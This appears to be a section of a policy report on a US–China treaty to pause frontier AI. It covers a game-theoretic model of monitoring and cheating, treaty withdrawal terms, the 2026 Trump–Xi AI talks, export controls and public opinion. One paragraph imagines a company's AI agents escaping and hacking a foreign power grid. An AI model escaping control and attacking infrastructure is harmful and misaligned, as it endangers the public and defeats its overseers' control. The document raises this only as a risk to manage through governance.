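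| A country's payoff | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can change the outcome because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery in time is p, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average, which is less than 2.5 once p is above 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But at 32%, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and a rival that found this intolerable would want much better monitoring.

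The threat to restart also has to be believable. In this example it is, because a country that finds its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. The country doesn't have to threaten sabotage or war, as deterrence by threat would require.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating, which here is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Let C be the payoff from cooperating, T from cheating successfully and R from racing. Let w be the number of months in which a country can still respond to cheating, and η the cost of monitoring good enough to discover cheating once a month on average. Cooperation is possible if, for both countries,

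ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter a country from cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring it would accept. If the two countries differ, the monitoring needed to deter the more tempted one must not exceed what each would accept. Gan sets η at 27, so the condition becomes 0.383/w ≤ 0.056, and each country needs at least 6.9 months to respond. Even then, both countries will race if each expects the other to.

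### Why the time to respond shrinks

Factories keep making chips during a pause, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power. It needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused, although neither country's models have visibly improved. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles every year.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for enough monitoring |
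|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Gan's example supports cooperation only until month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months.

Chips may be accumulating more slowly than Gan assumes. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If computing power doubled every nine months and the rest of the example stayed the same, Gan's equations would move the last date to about month 27. But Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026,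 doubling every five and a half months. That figure matters more if agents do most of the research, though Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

In this model, a treaty that stopped the growth in chips would keep time from running out. MIRI's draft treaty would track new chips but let factories keep making them.

Other changes to the example can matter more:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
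|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own secret advance also gets faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion | It never starts |

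Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. The last row counts against postponing an agreement until China has caught up. A rival with equal computing power could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too little time to respond at the assumed cost of monitoring.

Gan chose the values assigned to survival and control without evidence, because none exists. The cost of monitoring is also invented, and it covers money but not the secrets that inspections might expose. In the model, inspectors never raise false alarms and governments can't renegotiate. It also treats a country as having lost its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final level of capability first, at month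 39.6.

A more dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan replaced the 40% risk with the 80% from the simulation, an honest country would at first keep waiting rather than restart a race that would probably kill it. Its rival would know this and could cheat safely. After six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat of restarting it believable, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. So the exact dates mean little, and the model is more useful for explaining why a treaty that works in its first year might fail in its third.

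### How states leave agreements

A government can also leave openly. Finke surveyed past treaties on weapons and the environment and found that their exit provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave early. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
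| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody has left, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

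Several weapons treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member judges this for itself, which can cause lasting disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't accept that it left legally. But a government that knows it can leave is more likely to join, especially when its view of AI could change within a year.

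Finke recommends an AI agreement that lasts five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out when developers could safely resume, and the members would have to accept its conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to study the problem before agreeing on cuts. Finke would apply the limits on AI from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

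Under Finke's proposal, a member could withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members could be free to respond by the time it was ready. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could realistically catch up.

One weakness of this plan is that a deadlock over safety could presumably let the limits lapse, for example if the United States thought AI was safe enough and China didn't. Limits that stayed in force until everyone agreed to lift them would avoid this, but a member that felt trapped might then cheat. A fixed end date also gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and ideas to use once the limits end.

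Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's example. To keep an agreement going, members would need cheaper monitoring or stricter standards for how quickly inspectors must detect cheating. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other members learn of it at once and can prepare to restart on the same day.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

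When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. After Xi made a return visit in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would discuss risks and benefits and would next meet by November. It also said the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

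The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and hacked a Chinese power grid, the US government could quickly tell the Chinese government that nobody had ordered an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government embarrassed by an accident might also prefer to say nothing.

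Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

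China's official account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) included one sentence on AI, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more about safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The article didn't mention military AI or guardrails. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

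China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since Xi had already made a similar promise about nuclear weapons. But if Beijing hasn't made the promise publicly, Washington will find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking it. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list that an AI system has drawn up. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

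### What the Chinese government says it wants

Chinese officials have said repeatedly that they want common rules. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI well, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials said its members had reached an important consensus on AI, focused on safe and responsible use (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)).

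None of these statements mentions a pause, a limit on training or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Wang also spoke of developing AI together and sharing its benefits, which is a different aim from slowing it down. Beijing risks little by calling for rules while Trump opposes them, so its statements don't show what it would accept if Washington made a serious offer. They still make an offer more worthwhile, because Xi would have to explain why he was refusing something he had asked for.

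If governments refuse an agreement, the most likely reason is inspections. The London research institute Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training. That would rule out the simplest inspections, but Shavit tried to solve this problem with a scheme that gives inspectors hashes and test results instead of the models themselves. Nobody has yet publicly asked the Chinese government whether it would agree to such a scheme.

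### American resistance and export controls

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He then promised to block regulation that would stifle it. In Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he opposes any "robust" regulation. In the Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), the word is "globalist". Opposition to robust regulation would cover American laws as well as treaties, while "globalist" would fit his speech at the UN in September. Either version is hard to reconcile with a treaty that restrains American companies.

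The US government prefers to restrain China. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals and others use in cyberattacks. China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but nothing more advanced. The US government had eased its controls on the H200 around the time of the May summit, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened other controls by requiring licences for exports to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Before that, a scandal over alleged spying at Nvidia had encouraged members of Congress who want stricter controls.

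In Gan's model, such measures give the leader more time to respond to cheating. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, which would require better protection against theft and copying, raises it to almost 15 months. Export controls could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce.

Export controls could also make an agreement harder to negotiate or verify. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will lose its influence over China's chip supply, and inspectors will have to track chips from Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. The changes of 2026 show that it is willing to either tighten or relax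 them, but it has not yet made that offer.

### Whether it will take a crisis

Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to let a treaty do it. The UN can't overrule powerful members, and decisions by consensus tend to produce weak agreements. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026 alone.

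Governments also disagree about the facts. Chatham House argues that countries can't negotiate limits without a shared view of the risk, and that falling trust in scientists and the media makes such a view harder to reach. The scientists' dialogues are meant to overcome this difficulty.

This argument is partly out of date. Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, although Chatham House describes it as a peripheral concern for decision-makers. Gan also gives reasons to hope that governments will cooperate even without a disaster. Rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

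History partly supports each side. The 1963 test ban followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty almost ten years after the crisis. The ozone agreements are a mixed case. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and then agreed to binding cuts in Montreal in 1987. The discovery helped, but negotiators also already had a framework for responding to it.

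The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of the idea. It was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown, and the White House accord and the US-China incident channel followed within weeks of his essay, but neither limits what anyone may build. A larger incident might achieve more, but it might also start a confrontation if one country's AI had harmed the other country. And if alignment researchers are right about superintelligence, the first real crisis could kill everyone. Anyone who accepts Chatham House's forecast therefore has a reason to draft terms and test inspections now, so that governments can act on a smaller warning.

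### American voters and the midterm elections

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites the Quinnipiac poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each.

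These answers don't show that voters would accept a treaty with China, higher prices or slower medical research. People can also worry about AI but vote on other issues. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain but found little data for most other countries.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and industry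 groups poorly, and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

That legislation would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. A treaty would be harder to get, because only the president can negotiate one and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. Trump could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, as he did with the AI dialogue, but the next president could drop it just as easily. China's leaders would have to consider this before they gave up anything permanent. A five-year agreement signed in 2027 would outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and the United States has already left the Paris Agreement twice.

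### What other countries would gain

Countries without frontier AI would also suffer in any catastrophe but have almost no say over how developers avoid one. Given the risks in Gan's table, an American and Chinese pause would raise these countries' chance of survival from 60% to 90%, and they have no frontier programme to give up. On safety grounds alone, they have more reason to want an agreement than either superpower does.

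Many governments care more about getting AI than about regulating it. Chatham House says that poorer countries put access to chips and data ahead of regulation, and that richer countries without frontier companies have become less keen on strict rules because they fear being left out. Public opinion may push some governments the same way. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

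An AI treaty could let countries buy chips for monitored data centres and use approved models in return for joining. For Malaysia or Brazil, that might be better than the present arrangement, in which the US government alone decides which chips their data centres may have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exchange with most of its members, who gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and were promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. But it also obliged the existing nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and other members have complained for decades that those powers haven't done so. An AI treaty would probably cause the same resentment if it permanently restrained newcomers while the United States and China kept the strongest models.

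The countries that supply the chip industry have more to lose and more bargaining power. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea might sell less if companies stopped training larger models, although demand for chips to run existing models could make up for some of this. No treaty could track chips from the factory without their help, so they could ask for compensation or a seat on the body that sets the limits. MIRI's draft would at first reserve those seats for the United States and China.
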